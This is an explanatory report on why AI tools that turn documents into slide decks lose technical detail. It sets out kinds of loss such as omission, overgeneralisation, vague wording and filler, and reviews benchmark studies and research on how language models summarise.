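# Why AI Tools That Turn Documents into Slides Lose Technical Content

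## How a document becomes a slide deck, and what can be lost

A document-to-slide tool uses a language model to turn a document into a slide deck. The user uploads a research paper, a textbook chapter or a financial report, perhaps adds a sentence about the audience, and gets a finished deck some minutes later. Google alone offers two of these tools, one in Google Slides and the other in Gemini Notebook, a research assistant that was called NotebookLM until July 2026. Woodward (2026) announced the new name in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* and said the assistant had more than 30 million users. Research papers mostly still use the old name.

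The deck often keeps its source's topic, motivation and general claims but drops the numbers, conditions, methods and qualifications an expert would look for. This loss of technical content is called flattening.

Explanations of why these tools lose content often use four terms. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, which it learns to do from a very large body of text. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Addy Osmani's *Context Window* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of a word. The context window is the amount of text that a model can look back on while it writes, and Anthropic's *Glossary* describes it as a kind of "working memory". Preference training adjusts a model towards the answers that human or machine raters prefer. Developers use it because a model trained only to predict words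 is not good at following instructions, as Anthropic explains in its documentation.

### From file to slides

Automatic slide-making is older than today's language models. *SeaSlides* (2026) traces it to systems such as PPSGen, which in 2013 extracted the most important sentences from academic papers. Later systems build an outline, find material in the source to support it, and then make the slides. *UniPPTBench* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies rarely disclose how their products work. The clearest view of these steps therefore comes from research systems, including the one that Zhao and colleagues built.

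Their system first parses the document into text and images, then stores the content at three levels of detail: a condensed overview, a summary of each section, and short passages of the full text. The model plans the number of slides and the role of each using only the overview and the user's request. It then draws on the section summaries to expand the plan into an outline, with a title, a key message and some content points for every slide. The system searches the full-text passages for evidence to support each slide only after the outline is complete. A language model merges the outline and evidence into a description of the slide, and a separate component lays the slide out. A measurement that appears in neither the overview nor the summaries therefore reaches the deck only if some point in the outline happens to lead the search to it.

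Other systems plan differently. The system in *Design First, Code Later* (2026) chooses the deck's sections, allots slides to each, and then writes titles and concise bullet points to fit. The planner in *SLIDELAB* (Vats, Sharma and Wang, 2026) goes through every section, figure and table of a paper and drafts several candidate plans. A second model criticises them and picks the one with the most coherent flow. That plan gives each slide a title, a one-sentence takeaway, a pointer to the relevant part of the paper and a list of figures. After another model writes the slides, an editing step reorders them, merges the nearly empty ones and removes redundant ones. A layout step then inspects an image of each slide for overlapping or cut-off text, for up to three rounds. Finally, a model compares the deck with the paper to find unsupported claims and wrong numbers. This check helps catch errors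 in what the slides contain, but it does not flag results they leave out.

Users have some control over what goes into the deck. According to Google (2026), Google Slides users can edit or approve the outline before the tool makes any slides, which is probably the easiest time to notice that a results section is missing. Google's *Generate a Slide Deck in NotebookLM* describes a choice between a "Detailed Deck", with full text for reading alone, and "Presenter Slides", with key talking points for a speaker. The user can also set the length and write a prompt about audience and focus. Revising a finished deck is more limited because NotebookLM does not consult the sources at that stage, so the user has to supply any missing number they want restored.

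### Templates, code and images

Tools also differ in how they produce the slide itself. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SlidesGen-Bench*, sort them into three types.

Template-filling tools, such as Gamma, put text into ready-made slide layouts. Code-writing tools, such as those of the Chinese companies Zhipu and Skywork, have the model write a web page for each slide. This allows more precise typography and freer layouts, but converting the pages to PowerPoint loses some of that quality. Image tools draw each slide as a single picture, as NotebookLM's slide function did when Yang and colleagues tested it. These slides can look professionally designed, but the text is part of the picture, so a user can't correct a wrong number by clicking on it and typing.

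An image tool also depends heavily on the steps that prepare its input. In *InfoVis*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an image model for slides that accepts a written instruction of at most 4,096 tokens, plus a few pictures. A long paper does not fit within that limit, so an earlier step has to reduce it to a description of each slide.

The boundaries between the types are blurring. In *Do better research with NotebookLM* (June 2026), Wuellner and Bin Shafqat announced that the product could write and run code and output PowerPoint files. The type also probably matters less for flattening than it seems to, because in the research systems above the model writes most of the final wording before the layout step begins.

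### Four kinds of flattening

Omission, the simplest kind of loss, means a fact, step or condition in the source does not appear in the deck. Overgeneralisation means the deck states a claim more broadly than the source supports, for example by leaving out the population or conditions it applies to. Vague wording replaces a claim's specific content with a loose description, so that "fell by 12%" becomes "fell significantly". Filler is true but obvious material, such as general background, that takes up space needed for specific content.

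These problems harm a deck in different ways. Omission lowers coverage, the share of the source's key points that appear in the deck. Overgeneralisation lowers fidelity, the degree to which the source supports what the deck says. Vague wording can pass a check for either, because the point is present and the source supports it, but the reader can't use it. Filler can be accurate, but it takes up space that other points need, so they are left out.

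An old system that copied sentences out of a paper could flatten it mainly by omission, although a copied sentence might also lose a condition stated in a neighboring sentence. A language model writes new sentences, so it can flatten a paper in all four ways.

### How much has to go

Some content is lost because a slide deck holds far fewer words than its source. The source material given to slide tools in *PresentBench* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) averages 34 pages and about 19,900 tokens. A deck of 18 slides with 40 words each would have 720 words, or about 960 tokens at three quarters of a word per token, which is roughly a twentieth of the source. Each slide would have to cover about 830 words of the original.

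Both assumptions, 18 slides and 40 words a slide, look reasonable. Vats and colleagues measured decks from four systems, which averaged 19.4, 18.5, 19.7 and 14.2 slides. The mean of those figures is almost exactly 18. Decks made by people are about as long, with a median of 19 slides across the 958 government presentations in *PPTBench* (2025). Forty words a slide may even be a high estimate, since slides from recorded lectures in the *Multimodal Lecture Presentations Dataset* (2022) carry 29 written words on average. The lecturers also spoke about 186 words over each slide, more than six times what they had written on it, and people who receive a deck by email don't get that spoken explanation.

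Changing the assumptions moves the answer, but not by enough to remove the problem:

| Deck | Source | Deck text in tokens | Share of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 slides, 40 words each | 34 pages | 960 | 4.8% |
| 18 slides, 29 words each | 34 pages | about 700 | 3.5% |
| 36 slides, 40 words each | 34 pages | 1,920 | 9.6% |
| 18 slides, 40 words each | 128 pages | 960 | 1.3% |

The last row uses the average length of the long documents in Zhao and colleagues' tests, assuming those pages are as dense as the others.

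The limited space in the deck forces this compression, not the model's context window. Flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *parametric memory and context*, so the 34-page source would fit about fifty times.

A deck with a twentieth of a paper's words can also hold more than a twentieth of its content. A paper may state its main result in the abstract, introduction, results and conclusion, but a deck needs it only once. A chart copied from the source can carry dozens of numbers that a word count misses. Specific facts are also often short. "Below 5 °C" takes less room than "under certain environmental conditions". The word budget still limits how many facts a deck can hold, so some loss is unavoidable, but the budget gives little guidance on which facts to keep.

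### A constructed example

The following paragraph and both slides made from it are invented for illustration. The paragraph contains a method, a number, a condition and a caveat.

> We fitted acoustic loggers to 212 cast-iron water mains and raised an alarm when the sound level between 2 and 4 a.m. stayed above 35 dB on three consecutive nights. Over one year, the alarm detected 81% of the leaks that repair crews confirmed. Detection was reliable only where loggers were less than 150 m apart. We did not test plastic pipe, which carries sound less well.

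A flattened slide might read:

> Smarter leak detection with acoustic monitoring
>
> - Leaks waste water and raise costs for utilities
> - Acoustic loggers detect leaks in water mains
> - The approach achieved strong detection results
> - Supports faster, more proactive maintenance

This slide has the same number of words, 32:

> Noise alarm found 81% of leaks in cast-iron mains
>
> - Alarm: above 35 dB, 2–4 a.m., three nights running
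> - Loggers under 150 m apart
> - Plastic pipe not tested
> - 212 mains, one year's repairs

The losses on the flattened slide sort as follows.

| On the flattened slide | In the source | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Leaks waste water and raise costs for utilities" | Nothing; any reader in the field knows it | Filler |
| "Acoustic loggers detect leaks in water mains" | Cast-iron mains, with loggers less than 150 m apart | Overgeneralisation |
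| "strong detection results" | 81% of confirmed leaks over one year | Vague wording |
| "Supports faster, more proactive maintenance" | Nothing about maintenance | Filler, close to an unsupported claim |
| No line | The alarm rule, the number of mains, the plastic-pipe caveat | Omission |

These kinds of loss overlap. Dropping the caveat about plastic pipe is an omission, and it also helps make "water mains" too broad. An engineer whose network is mostly plastic could read the flattened slide, notice nothing wrong, and buy the loggers.

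The example condenses its source less than a real deck would. It reduces 67 words to 32, whereas a slide in an 18-slide deck has to cover about 830. At that rate, even a careful author would leave out most of the details in most paragraphs and might drop this one altogether. The flattened slide may still be enough for a manager who only wants to know what the project is about, and a speaker who knows the study could mention the 81% aloud.

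The two slides are equally long, so a lack of space cannot explain why a tool would produce the less specific one. Part of the reason may be that the language model's training left it more inclined to write general statements than specific ones. The people and automatic metrics that judge decks may add to this, since a judge who never opens the source can assess little beyond how clear the deck looks. A tool's design could also be enough to cause the loss, if the tool condenses the source before writing the slides. Or the slide format, combined with a request as loose as "make a deck from this paper", may lead any author, human or machine, to leave out detail.

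## How much technical content slide tools lose

Decks made by recent slide tools cover most of a research paper's main points but leave out much of the detail behind them. Vats and colleagues measured both on the same 100 papers in September 2026. Four of the five tools they tested covered between 89% and 99% of the key points. When a model answered more detailed questions using only the decks, it got between 16% and 28% of them wrong.

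Figures like these depend heavily on which facts the tester counts, and on how much the request told the tool to include.

### Quizzing a model on the deck

The most direct way to measure the loss is a quiz. One model writes questions from the source, and another tries to answer them using only the deck. A wrong answer suggests that the fact is missing from the deck or wrong there.

In January 2026, Yang and colleagues published SlidesGen-Bench, a large test of this kind. It used 189 documents, about half compiled from Wikipedia and the rest practical material such as business plans, product launches and work reports. For each document, a model picked out four to six hard figures and six to eight concepts, each with a supporting quotation. After a second pass to check the quotations and remove trivial points, the model wrote ten multiple-choice questions, five on concepts and five on data.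 To mark a deck, one model transcribed every slide, including any values visible in charts, and another answered the questions from the transcript.

| Product | Least rich documents | Richest documents | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 92.0% | 84.1% | 88.3% |
| Kimi (image mode) | 91.6% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Quark | 90.5% | 69.8% | 81.4% |
| Skywork | 82.6% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| NotebookLM | 86.0% | 69.8% | 74.2% |
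| Gamma | 75.6% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| Average of all nine products and modes | 86.8% | 76.7% | 81.1% |

"Richness" here is a weighted score, 70% text length and 30% number of images. Yang and colleagues label it "difficulty" in their results, but a long, easy document scores higher than a short, dense one. The ten-point fall in the bottom row therefore shows that decks lose more from longer documents, not that they lose more from harder ones.

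The documents are also short. They average 4,525 characters, or roughly 750 words, about what 18 slides with 40 words each can hold. The least rich ones typically have fewer than 2,500 characters, around 400 words. A tool could have fit nearly all of that text on the slides, yet 13% of the answers were still wrong, so lack of space can't explain much of the error.

The tool did not cause some of the errors. Yang and colleagues sorted the 2,499 wrong answers, out of 13,023, by cause. Their text attributes 57.7% of the errors to missing content, which matches their breakdown by product, but their count by error type gives 61.7%. By these figures, the deck lacked the required fact in 11% to 12% of all answers. For example, one deck on 5G explained the technology but omitted which country had deployed it commercially first.

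The next largest group of errors is values that differ from the expected answer. These make up 22% of errors in the count by type and about 36% in the breakdown by product. Some may not be mistakes. For example, one marketing slide included "44% less expensive" where the expected answer was a different statistic. In another 7% of errors, the fact was on the slide but the transcribing model failed to read it.

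Zhipu keeps more of the source than Gamma and also gets more of it right. Missing content accounts for about 5% of all questions for Zhipu and 18% for Gamma, while value mismatches account for about 5.7% and 9.5%. Yang and colleagues see a trade-off between keeping content and getting it right, because value mismatches make up about half of the errors for the best tools and only 32% for Gamma. But the best tools make far fewer errors overall, so a larger share of their errors can still be a smaller number of mismatches.

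The accuracy scores probably overstate how much content the decks keep. Each question has four options, and the answering model is allowed to make its "best inference" when the slides don't cover the point. If it guessed at random whenever the deck lacked the answer, decks from the richest documents would contain about 69% of the answers, or (76.7 − 25) / 75. General knowledge would make the guesses better than random, especially on Wikipedia topics, so the true share would be lower still. The correction would be smaller if the model usually reported that the information was missing instead of guessing.

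Separate scores for concept and data questions could show directly whether tools keep ideas and drop figures, but Yang and colleagues report only the combined score. The two types of question count equally, so if the model did at least as well on concepts as on data, its data score for the richest documents must lie between 53% and 77%. It would be 53% if the model got every concept question right. Yang and colleagues also found the highest error rates on data-heavy topics such as cryptocurrency, so the data score is probably below 77%.

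### Stated facts and general ideas

In *SlideGen*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) score the two kinds of content separately. They took 200 papers that leading AI conferences had selected for talks and generated 100 questions on each. Fifty were "verbatim" questions, which the paper's text answers directly, and fifty were "interpretive" ones, which tested higher-level understanding. Six models that can read images then answered the questions from the slide decks.

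| How the deck was made | Verbatim | Interpretive | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlideGen with GPT-4o | 73.6% | 92.3% | 18.7 |
| SlideGen with GPT-5 | 72.9% | 87.5% | 14.6 |
| Web-page slides by GPT-5 | 72.6% | 86.1% | 13.5 |
| PPTAgent with GPT-5 | 62.3% | 76.9% | 14.6 |
| PPTAgent with GPT-4o | 55.2% | 56.9% | 1.7 |
| Slide images by GPT-4o | 39.9% | 60.4% | 20.5 |

The 14 combinations of tool and model in the study average 62% on verbatim questions and 75% on interpretive ones. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to slides compressing long sentences into bullets and figures that preserve the gist.

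That is probably part of the reason, but interpretive questions are also easier to answer without the deck. A reader who knows the field can often work out why a method might help, but not how many participants the study had or the exact error rate.

The results for the slide images made by GPT-4o support this reading. From these images, commercial models correctly answered 71% of the interpretive questions and 31% of the verbatim ones, while open models answered 50% and 49%. Both groups saw the same slides, so the 21-point difference on interpretive questions means that some of the score must come from the model reading them. The decks may therefore hold less of the paper's reasoning than 75% suggests.

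The verbatim score also needs careful interpretation, because a quiz with fifty factual questions will include facts that a good author would leave off a slide. The right score for a deck is therefore well below 100%. Slide images also lose points when the model draws letters badly, which is a different problem from leaving a fact out. As a check on the method, five PhD students took the quiz for five of the papers, and their scores agreed well with the models'. This is some evidence that the models are reliable readers, though the sample is small.

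### When the request lists the content

PresentBench, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues released in March 2026, has 238 tasks based on research papers, textbook chapters, financial reports, product brochures and speeches. The researchers tell the tool what they want in each task, because it is hard to fault a tool for leaving out a fact that nobody asked for. The instructions average 2,300 tokens, or about 1,700 words.

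One of these instructions, for a textbook chapter on data storage, lists the required content section by section, down to the rule for negating a binary number. It requires 21 to 35 slides, at least seven with quantitative content, and forbids omitting material "simply because it is technical or detailed".

A judge model then answers a checklist that averages 54 yes-or-no items per task, plus one item for every slide. The overall score is the mean of five scores calculated from the results. NotebookLM had the highest overall score, 62.5.

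| Score | What the judge checks | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation fundamentals | Clear theme, logical order, concise and correct language | 81.0 |
| Visual design and layout | Legible text, consistent design, no harmful overlaps | 62.8 |
| Content completeness | The requested content appears | 67.8 |
| Content correctness | The requested content appears and agrees with the source | 56.0 |
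| Content fidelity | Everything on each slide traces back to the source | 45.1 |

Even when given a detailed list, the best tool failed about a third of the completeness items. That doesn't mean it left out a third of the requested facts, because the judge must answer "no" when a deck only partly meets a requirement, and many items combine several requirements. One item in the data-storage task covers three classes of storage device and four measures of their performance, so a deck that omits one measure fails the whole item.

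Completeness scores are higher than correctness scores partly because of how they are defined. A missing item lowers both scores, while an item that is present but wrong lowers only correctness. If the two checklists covered exactly the same points, NotebookLM's scores of 67.8 for completeness and 56.0 for correctness would mean that about 83% of the content it included was correct. For PPTAgent, which scored 60.2 and 37.9, the figure would be 63%.

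The two lists also differ in how much detail they require. For the data-storage chapter, a deck passes one completeness item if it introduces Hamming distance, a count of the positions at which two bit patterns differ. To pass the matching correctness item, it must give the rule that detecting *x* errors takes a distance of *x* + 1 and correcting them takes 2*x* + 1. A slide saying only that "Hamming distance helps correct errors" would pass the completeness item but fail the correctness item, even though it contains nothing false. Chen and colleagues interpret the gap between the scores as a sign of frequent factual and numerical mistakes, but vague wording probably accounts for some of it.

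Vague wording can raise a fidelity score, because a single unsupported detail is enough to fail a slide and vague slides make fewer specific claims. Gamma had the best fidelity score of the eight systems, 54.1, and the second-worst completeness score, 54.3. The pattern isn't consistent across all eight, but it is a reason not to measure technical quality by fidelity alone.

PresentBench can't show how tools respond to a request like "make a deck from this paper", because its instructions specify much of what to include. They even supply some of the facts. The data-storage instruction gives the sound sampling rate of 44,100 samples a second, so a tool could put that number on a slide without finding it in the chapter. A bare request would probably produce a less complete deck. Chen and colleagues also warn that the benchmark has little coverage of specialised fields such as medicine and law,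 where a missing condition could matter most.

### High coverage with lost detail

The coverage figures from September 2026 look much better than any of these scores. They come from ConfArena, an evaluation in which Vats and colleagues use models to imitate a conference talk. An "examiner" model reads the paper and lists the key points a talk should convey, such as the motivation, new method and main experimental findings. It also compares each slide with the paper to find unsupported claims and wrong numbers.

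Three more models play an expert reviewer, a learner and a listener from another field. They see only the slides and ask questions when something is unclear. A model with access to the whole paper answers as its author. For each question, the examiner then decides whether the slides omitted the information, explained it badly or put it in an unreadable figure, or whether the question went beyond the talk. The coverage score depends only on the examiner's list of key points.

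Vats and colleagues also gave decks from the same papers the quiz from SlidesGen-Bench, which makes it possible to compare the two measures directly.

| Tool | Key points covered | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPTAgent | 61% | 74% |
| Manus | 89% | 72% |
| Kimi Slides | 91% | 79% |
| DeepPresenter | 94% | 76% |
| SlideLab | 99% | 84% |

Slides can cover most of a document's key points and still lose a lot of detail. Manus covered 28 percentage points more of the key points than PPTAgent but did slightly worse on the quiz. SlideLab, built by Vats and colleagues, covered almost everything on the examiner's list, but the model still got about one question in six wrong.

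The two results are consistent because one key point can contain several facts. If a paper has 12 key points, each with five specific facts such as a sample size or an operating condition, a deck that mentions every point but gives only two facts for each covers 100% of the points and 40% of the facts. The flattened slide about leak detection in the previous section would do well on a checklist limited to the motivation, the method and whether it worked, but badly on a quiz about the alarm threshold.

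Half of the quiz questions are about concepts, so quiz accuracy may understate the loss of figures. If the model did at least as well on concepts as on data, it answered between 44% and 72% of the data questions correctly from Manus decks, and between 68% and 84% from SlideLab decks. Even at the top of the range for SlideLab, the best tool, the model would have answered 16% of the data questions incorrectly.

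The high coverage figures also depend on the judge. The main results use GPT-5.4 for every role. When Vats and colleagues ran the evaluation on 30 papers with Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, coverage was 69% for Manus and 75% for DeepPresenter, compared with 89% and 94% in the main test. Kimi Slides and SlideLab stayed above 92%. The smaller set of papers may account for some of the difference, and SlideLab used a different mix of models in that run, but a drop of about 20 points for two tools is large, so the 89% to 99% range is better read as a generous estimate.

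Another experiment shows how coarse these measurements are. Vats and colleagues took 15 good SlideLab decks and deliberately damaged them. Dropping a slide lowered coverage from 92% to 90% and quiz accuracy from 98% to 97%. Each deck had ten quiz questions, so the drop in accuracy amounts to one or two questions out of 150. Replacing a correct number with a false one left the quiz score unchanged, presumably because no question was about that number. On PresentBench, the same change raised the pass rate for content items from 27.5% to 45%. The rate should have fallen, so the increase looks like noise.

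The tests can distinguish a tool that often misses main points from one that rarely does, but they are much less reliable for checking whether a particular deck has lost its most important caveat. A ten-question quiz covers only a few of the facts in a paper, and a model chose those facts because they looked important. If the model that makes the deck selects facts in a similar way, the quiz is least likely to cover the facts that the deck leaves out.

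A deck that covers more of a paper can also contain more errors, so users can't assume that its details are right. DeepPresenter averaged 2.08 unsupported or incorrect items per slide in the main ConfArena results, or roughly 38 in a deck of average length, while PPTAgent averaged 0.98 per slide. SlideLab had both the highest coverage and the fewest such errors, 0.71 per slide, so higher coverage doesn't have to mean more errors.

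### Whether newer tools lose less

Newer tools seem to miss fewer main points. PPTAgent, from 2025, covered 61% of them in the main ConfArena results, while the four newer tools covered at least 89%. Better models don't fully explain the difference, because Vats and colleagues ran both PPTAgent and DeepPresenter on GPT-5.5. The evidence of progress on detail is much weaker, since those two tools scored 74% and 76% on the quiz.

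Changing the model inside a tool gives a cleaner test of whether newer models keep more content. Liang and colleagues ran five deck-making methods with both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. Accuracy on verbatim questions rose for four: from 55% to 62% for PPTAgent, from 68% to 75% for PosterAgent, from 68% to 73% for web-page slides, and from 40% to 60% for slide images. It fell slightly for SlideGen, from 73.6% to 72.9%. GPT-5 sometimes misread instructions that had worked with GPT-4o, and it tended to write more sections with fewer bullet points each. The GPT-5 decks still failed to support correct answers to between 25% and 40% of the verbatim questions.

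Comparing scores across studies is less useful because the sources differed in length. Average quiz accuracy was 81% in January 2026 for documents averaging about 750 words, and between 72% and 84% in September for full research papers. Similar scores on much longer sources could mean the tools improved. But the quiz always had ten questions, and ten questions about a long paper may concentrate on facts that any reasonable deck would mention.

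Other tests from the second half of 2026 look more closely at technical material. *SeaSlides*, from August, compared several systems and found one of them, KCTV, compact and readable but "substantially weaker on rich technical content". *ReDeck*, from September, includes a quiz that sorts its questions into contributions, methods, experiments and limitations. These categories are better for studying flattening than a division into concepts and data, because limitations are often plain sentences with no numbers. However, *ReDeck* checked its automatic marking against human annotators on only ten content questions, two of them about limitations, so small differences between the categories would need caution.

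Leaving out some content is also right for some audiences, and a single coverage score can't reflect that. *X+Slides* (2026) therefore weights questions by how useful they are to a particular audience. It gives credit only when the answer is visible on the slides and agrees with the source, so a tool can't raise its score by inventing something the audience would like to know.

In the tests so far, the best tools of 2026 rarely skip a paper's central method or result, and newer models usually keep somewhat more of its stated facts. The tools still lose substantial detail. The newest test dates from September, so none covers models released since then.

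### Whether people lose as much

None of these studies reports content scores for human-made decks on the same measures, even though several teams had suitable decks. The 100 papers in the ConfArena test come from a collection that pairs each paper with a deck, but Vats and colleagues scored only the machine-made decks. Chen and colleagues prioritized sources that already had matching slides, but used only the source documents. Yang and colleagues collected about 30,000 human-made slides and templates, which they used to choose topics and study visual design.

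*AI-Generated Slides* (2026) compares AI-generated slides with an instructor's own in a real course. The researchers used AI tools to make ten segments of the lecture slides, and the instructor made the rest without AI. The researchers matched the AI slides to the instructor's visual style so that students couldn't identify them by appearance. This design is useful for studying how students perceive the slides, but it can't show whether the AI tools or the instructor kept more technical content. The two sets covered different parts of the course, and the instructor could delete content from the AI slides before teaching.

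Human authors must also lose a lot, because they have the same limited space. A typical conference deck might even score lower than SlideLab's on a quiz, because the quiz wouldn't count what the speaker says aloud.

A fair comparison would give human and machine authors the same paper, audience and slide limit, then test both decks with the same questions. It should also assess decks for reading separately from decks for speaking, and count the speaker's words as part of a spoken presentation. Running the existing quiz on the 100 human-made decks would be an easy first step. Until someone does this comparison, the measured losses show how much detail is missing from AI-made decks, but not whether a person would have kept it.

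## The view that models prefer general statements to specific ones

One explanation for flattening is that the language model tends to write general statements rather than specific ones, whatever software surrounds it. "Prefer" here only describes this pattern in the model's writing. If the view is right, the same losses should appear when someone pastes a paper into a chatbot and asks for a summary, with no outline, template or slide involved. Researchers have compared these plain summaries with ones written by people, but none of the slide studies has compared generated decks with decks made by people.

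According to this view, models keep a study's topic and drop its statistics when they select content. The view also holds that models overgeneralise the findings they keep when they word them, so that a result from one trial becomes a claim about all patients. The evidence for each claim comes mainly from one study published in 2025.

### What survives as a summary shrinks

A model limited to a ten-word summary has to drop almost everything, so it presumably keeps the facts it ranks highest. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes et al., 2025) uses this idea to measure salience, the importance a model gives to a piece of information.

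The researchers asked 13 models to summarise documents in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, five times at each length. The documents were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language processing, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts. For each type of document, GPT-4o then read summaries of different lengths and wrote questions that most documents of that type would answer, such as what treatment a trial tested. After the researchers merged questions with the same meaning, 58 remained, between 10 and 21 for each type.

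Next, a smaller model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into single claims. A checking model decided which of those claims each summary supported. The score for a question is called its answerability:

*f*(*t*, *s*) = (1 / |*A*|) × Σ *e*(*a*, *s*)

Here *t* is the question, *s* is the summary, and *A* is the set of claims in the full answer. The term *e*(*a*, *s*) is 1 if the summary supports claim *a* and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over every claim in *A*. Answerability is therefore the share of the full answer's claims that the summary supports. In the invented leak study from the first section, the answer to "How does the alarm work?" contains four claims: the alarm uses acoustic loggers, listens between 2 and 4 a.m., has a threshold of 35 dB, and requires the noise to last three nights. A summary that mentions only the loggers scores 0.25.

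For clinical trials, the study's focus and the condition being treated scored well even in 10-word summaries. Study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. How often the abstracts discussed a topic didn't explain this order. Only 26% of them discussed adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts covered adverse effects fairly consistently.

To find out whether this order matches what specialists want, Trienes and colleagues asked 18 experts to rate each question's importance from 1 to 5. They also asked the models to rate the questions directly. The paper gives these scores for 11 of the 58 questions, with the answerability scores from 200-word summaries converted to the same scale:

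| Type of document | Question | Models' summaries | Models' own ratings | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | Main outcome | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Clinical trial | Main treatment | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Clinical trial | Comparison between groups | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Clinical trial | Significant statistical results | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Clinical trial | How participants were selected and divided | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
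| Clinical trial | Implications and recommendations | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Astrophysics | Main findings | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Astrophysics | Relation to existing models or theories | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Astrophysics | Challenges or limitations addressed | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Astrophysics | Broader context or field | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Astrophysics | Limitations noted by the study | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

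The table contains the best evidence for the selection claim. All three physicians gave statistical results the top score, but the summaries scored only 2.5 on them. If the conversion is linear, the summaries kept about 38% of the statistical claims. There was little need to cut so much, since the trial abstracts average 290 words and the limit was 200. The summaries kept almost all of the recommendations, which the physicians rated 2.0, and almost all of the broader context in astrophysics.

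Some rows don't fit the view. The summaries gave more space to how participants were chosen and divided, a technical detail, than the physicians wanted. The astrophysicists didn't rate limitations highly either. The researchers picked these questions as examples, so the other 47 might show a weaker pattern.

The experts' reasons suggest that part of the mismatch concerns the intended reader. One physician wrote that working out the implications was the reader's job, and some astrophysicists thought experts would supply the context themselves. The instruction to the models did not specify a reader, and a student might need context that an astrophysicist finds useless.

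### How strong the selection evidence is

In the main result, models' selections correlate only weakly with experts' ratings, at 0.24 on average, where 1 would mean that both put the questions in the same order and 0 would mean no relation. But the experts also disagreed with each other, which limits how well any summary could match them. Trienes and colleagues found that summaries made of randomly picked text scored nearly as well as the models' summaries.

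| Type of document | Experts with each other | Models' summaries with experts | Random summaries with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Related-work sections | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics discussions | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Random text probably does this well because some answers can be found throughout the document. For example, almost any sentence from a trial abstract shows what condition the trial was about.

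The models look better in some areas than the average suggests. In astrophysics, they agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. On meetings, the four models with separate results scored between 0.51 and 0.59, close to the experts' 0.60. The clearest shortfall is in clinical trials, where the experts agreed with each other moderately well and the models did no better than random text. Clinical trials are an important case for technical content, but the ratings come from only three physicians.

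The low score for statistics may also come partly from the formula. A trial abstract might report eight statistics when a physician would quote only one. A summary containing only that one would score 0.125 on the statistics question, even if the physician thought it ideal. A summary can get full marks much more easily on a question whose answer is a single claim. The physicians rated how important statistics are, not how many a summary should include.

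However, the study may underestimate the loss of the most specialised details, such as an operating temperature or a sample's purity. GPT-4o wrote the questions from summaries that models had already made, so they, like the quizzes on slide decks, may not cover what models usually leave out.

When the same model summarised the same document five times, it chose largely the same claims each time, with agreement of 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models from the same developer didn't consistently agree with each other more than with other developers' models, so a user can't count on avoiding the pattern by switching developers.

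The models' own ratings of importance are perhaps the most useful result. GPT-4o's direct ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.53 on average, which is higher than the experts' agreement with each other, but only at 0.50 with its own summaries. GPT-4o could therefore identify much of what experts consider important, but its summaries didn't fully follow its ratings. The selection problem therefore looks easier to fix than a lack of knowledge would be, and Trienes and colleagues suggest telling the model which content has priority.

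Specialists seem to notice which information a summary includes, and a reader can dislike an accurate summary for what it leaves out. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers most often associated expert-written summaries with the focus of the information, which had 14 mentions, compared with 12 for completeness and only 3 for correctness.

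It isn't clear how far these results apply to slide decks. A deck with a twentieth of its source's words is compressed about as much as a 14-word summary of a trial abstract, and little beyond the topic survives in 14 words. But a deck of 720 words still has room for many facts. The study is evidence that context and recommendations tend to crowd out statistics, but it doesn't provide a rate that applies to slides.

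### How models word what they keep

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined the wording of 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

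Two coders looked for three kinds of broad conclusion in each text. A generic drops any number or quantifier and describes a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective". A present-tense conclusion describes what happened in a study as something that happens now. An action-guiding conclusion turns a finding into a recommendation, so that "patients benefited from the therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend the therapy". The coders classed a text as generalised if it had at least one of these, and as restricted otherwise. A third researcher coded 100 texts without knowing where they came from, and agreement between coders was high.

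The main score, the rate of overgeneralisation, is the percentage of summaries that contain a generalised conclusion minus the percentage of original abstracts that do. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. LLaMA 3.3 included one in 89 of the summaries it wrote in response to a simple request, so its rate is 69%.

| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" request | Accuracy request |
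|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31% | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21% | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |
| Claude 2 | −1% | | |

The range of 26% to 73% in the study's abstract covers only the three worst models, across all three requests. Results varied widely between models. The summaries from Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, which suggests that language models can summarise without overgeneralising.

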